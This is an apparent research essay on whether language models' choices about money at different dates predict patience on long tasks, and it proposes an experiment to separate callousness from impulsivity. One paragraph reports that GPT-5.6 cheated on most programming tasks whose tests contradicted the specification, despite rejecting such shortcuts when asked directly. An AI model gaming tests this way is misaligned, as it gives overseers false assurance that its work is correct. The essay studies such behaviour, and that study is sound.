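Language models don't always follow direct instructions about how much to value the future. In *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance*, Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues (2025) told 12 models to be either future-oriented or present-oriented, then had them choose between small sums of money at different dates. Only DeepSeek-Reasoner and Grok-3-mini clearly shifted their choices as instructed. GPT-4o's choices became less patient when it was told to be future-oriented. Some of the other models gave the same answer every time, and some answered almost at random. These models are now old, and the two that shifted as instructed were trained to reason before answering, as most leading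 models now are.

### Do answers about money predict behaviour?

A language model can't spend a cash reward and doesn't have to wait for one. In a pilot test by Ozer and Nti, Qwen chose the larger, later reward all 27 times, with the explanation that an AI has no "immediate financial need or subjective time preference". A model that ignored the dates and always picked the larger amount would get the same score for patience.

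Rios-Sialer and colleagues tested whether models take dates into account. They offered a choice between $20,000 in six months and a much larger sum in ten years, with a deadline. When the deadline was one to five years, only the smaller sum could arrive in time, but the 4-billion-parameter model still chose the larger one about half the time, depending mostly on which option was listed first. Of the 29 other models they tested, only leading commercial ones, such as the Claude family and GPT-5.4, chose correctly at least 95 percent of the time. Some low values of k may therefore reflect a failure to use the dates rather than patience.

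A model's self-description can also change without its choices changing. Berg and Lulla found a second set of features by searching the labels for words such as "narcissistic". Amplifying these raised the model's Dark Triad score from 2.56 to 2.96 but had no significant effect on its choices in the scenarios.

One-off choices may also fail to predict behaviour in longer interactions. In *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026) gave three models 15 tests of how they would divide money or support environmental causes. The models gave another person's payoff about as much weight as their own in these tests, but almost none in games of up to five rounds about contributing to a common fund or limiting use of a shared resource.

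Ozer and Nti found an even larger gap between what models say and what they do. They gave models programming tasks in which one test contradicted the specification, so no honest solution could pass every test. GPT-5.6 had rejected the shortcut in all 200 of its workplace dilemmas, but it cheated in 103 of 120 programming tasks. Two Claude models never cheated. These results aren't evidence of impatience, because Ozer and Nti had told the models that a solution had to pass every test to be accepted. When the researchers added that the specification took priority and that reporting a conflict was acceptable, all seven models stopped cheating. But if a model's stated views on cheating are such a poor guide to whether it will cheat, its choices between imaginary sums may be an equally poor guide to whether it will rush a month-long project.

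### The missing experiment

A better test would make a model callous without teaching it to be impulsive, then measure its patience over a long task. No study published by late 2026 appears to have done this. The training material is easy to assemble, because the psychopathy questionnaire that Lulla and colleagues used has about a dozen statements on coldness, such as "I'm a soft-hearted person", which a callous person would reject. Researchers could train one version of a model on these statements and another on the statements about impulsiveness. A third version, trained on neutral statements, would show whether the training itself had damaged the model. This matters because Lulla and colleagues' models became worse at following instructions, and a damaged model may plan badly for reasons unrelated to its character.

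| Training | If the model has inherited the link | If it hasn't |
|---|---|---|
| Callous statements | Harms others more and becomes hasty | Harms others more but stays patient |
| Impulsive statements | Becomes hasty and harms others more | Becomes hasty but stays considerate |
| Neutral statements | No change | No change |

The tasks would have to keep the two traits apart. Cheating a customer for a quick profit could be a sign of either, so a test of patience should involve choices that affect only the agent's own success. Suppose an agent runs a simulated factory and can skip a service that costs 100 units, knowing that a breakdown costing 300 units will certainly follow 30 days later. If δ is its daily discount factor, skipping the service is worthwhile when:

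100 > 300 × δ³⁰

This is true when δ is below about 0.964. If the breakdown comes after 90 days instead, the threshold is about 0.988. An agent that pays for the service in the first case but skips it in the second therefore has a discount factor between about 0.964 and 0.988. In a separate part of the task, the agent could sell faulty goods to customers who would never find out. That would measure callousness, because cheating them has no later consequences for the agent.

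The same task could distinguish the three kinds of short-sightedness. An agent that predicts the breakdown but still skips the service is discounting the future. One that fails to predict the breakdown is planning badly, and one that skips the service only when it has to answer without reasoning first is acting on impulse.

Among Spanish prisoners, the affective and lifestyle facets of psychopathy correlate at 0.36. If a model copied this pattern, training that made it two standard deviations more callous would also make it about 0.7 standard deviations more impulsive. A much larger increase in impulsivity would suggest that the model had learned a stereotype that exaggerates the link between the two traits.

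Abels and colleagues have already collected data that could give a first hint. They gave their models 24 sets of instructions, some wholly selfish and some wholly altruistic. From the models' choices in the games, they estimated a discount factor and how often each model considered only the current round. Their main analysis compares what the different characters valued, but the same estimates would also allow a comparison of how patient they were. The answer would be tentative, because the games were short and, as they point out, a small contribution may reflect selfishness, impatience or poor planning. Selfishness is also milder than callousness, since a selfish person may still feel guilty.

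It would also be worth repeating the experiment on the same model before and after reinforcement learning on long tasks. This training should reduce any impatience the model has copied from people, but not necessarily its callousness.
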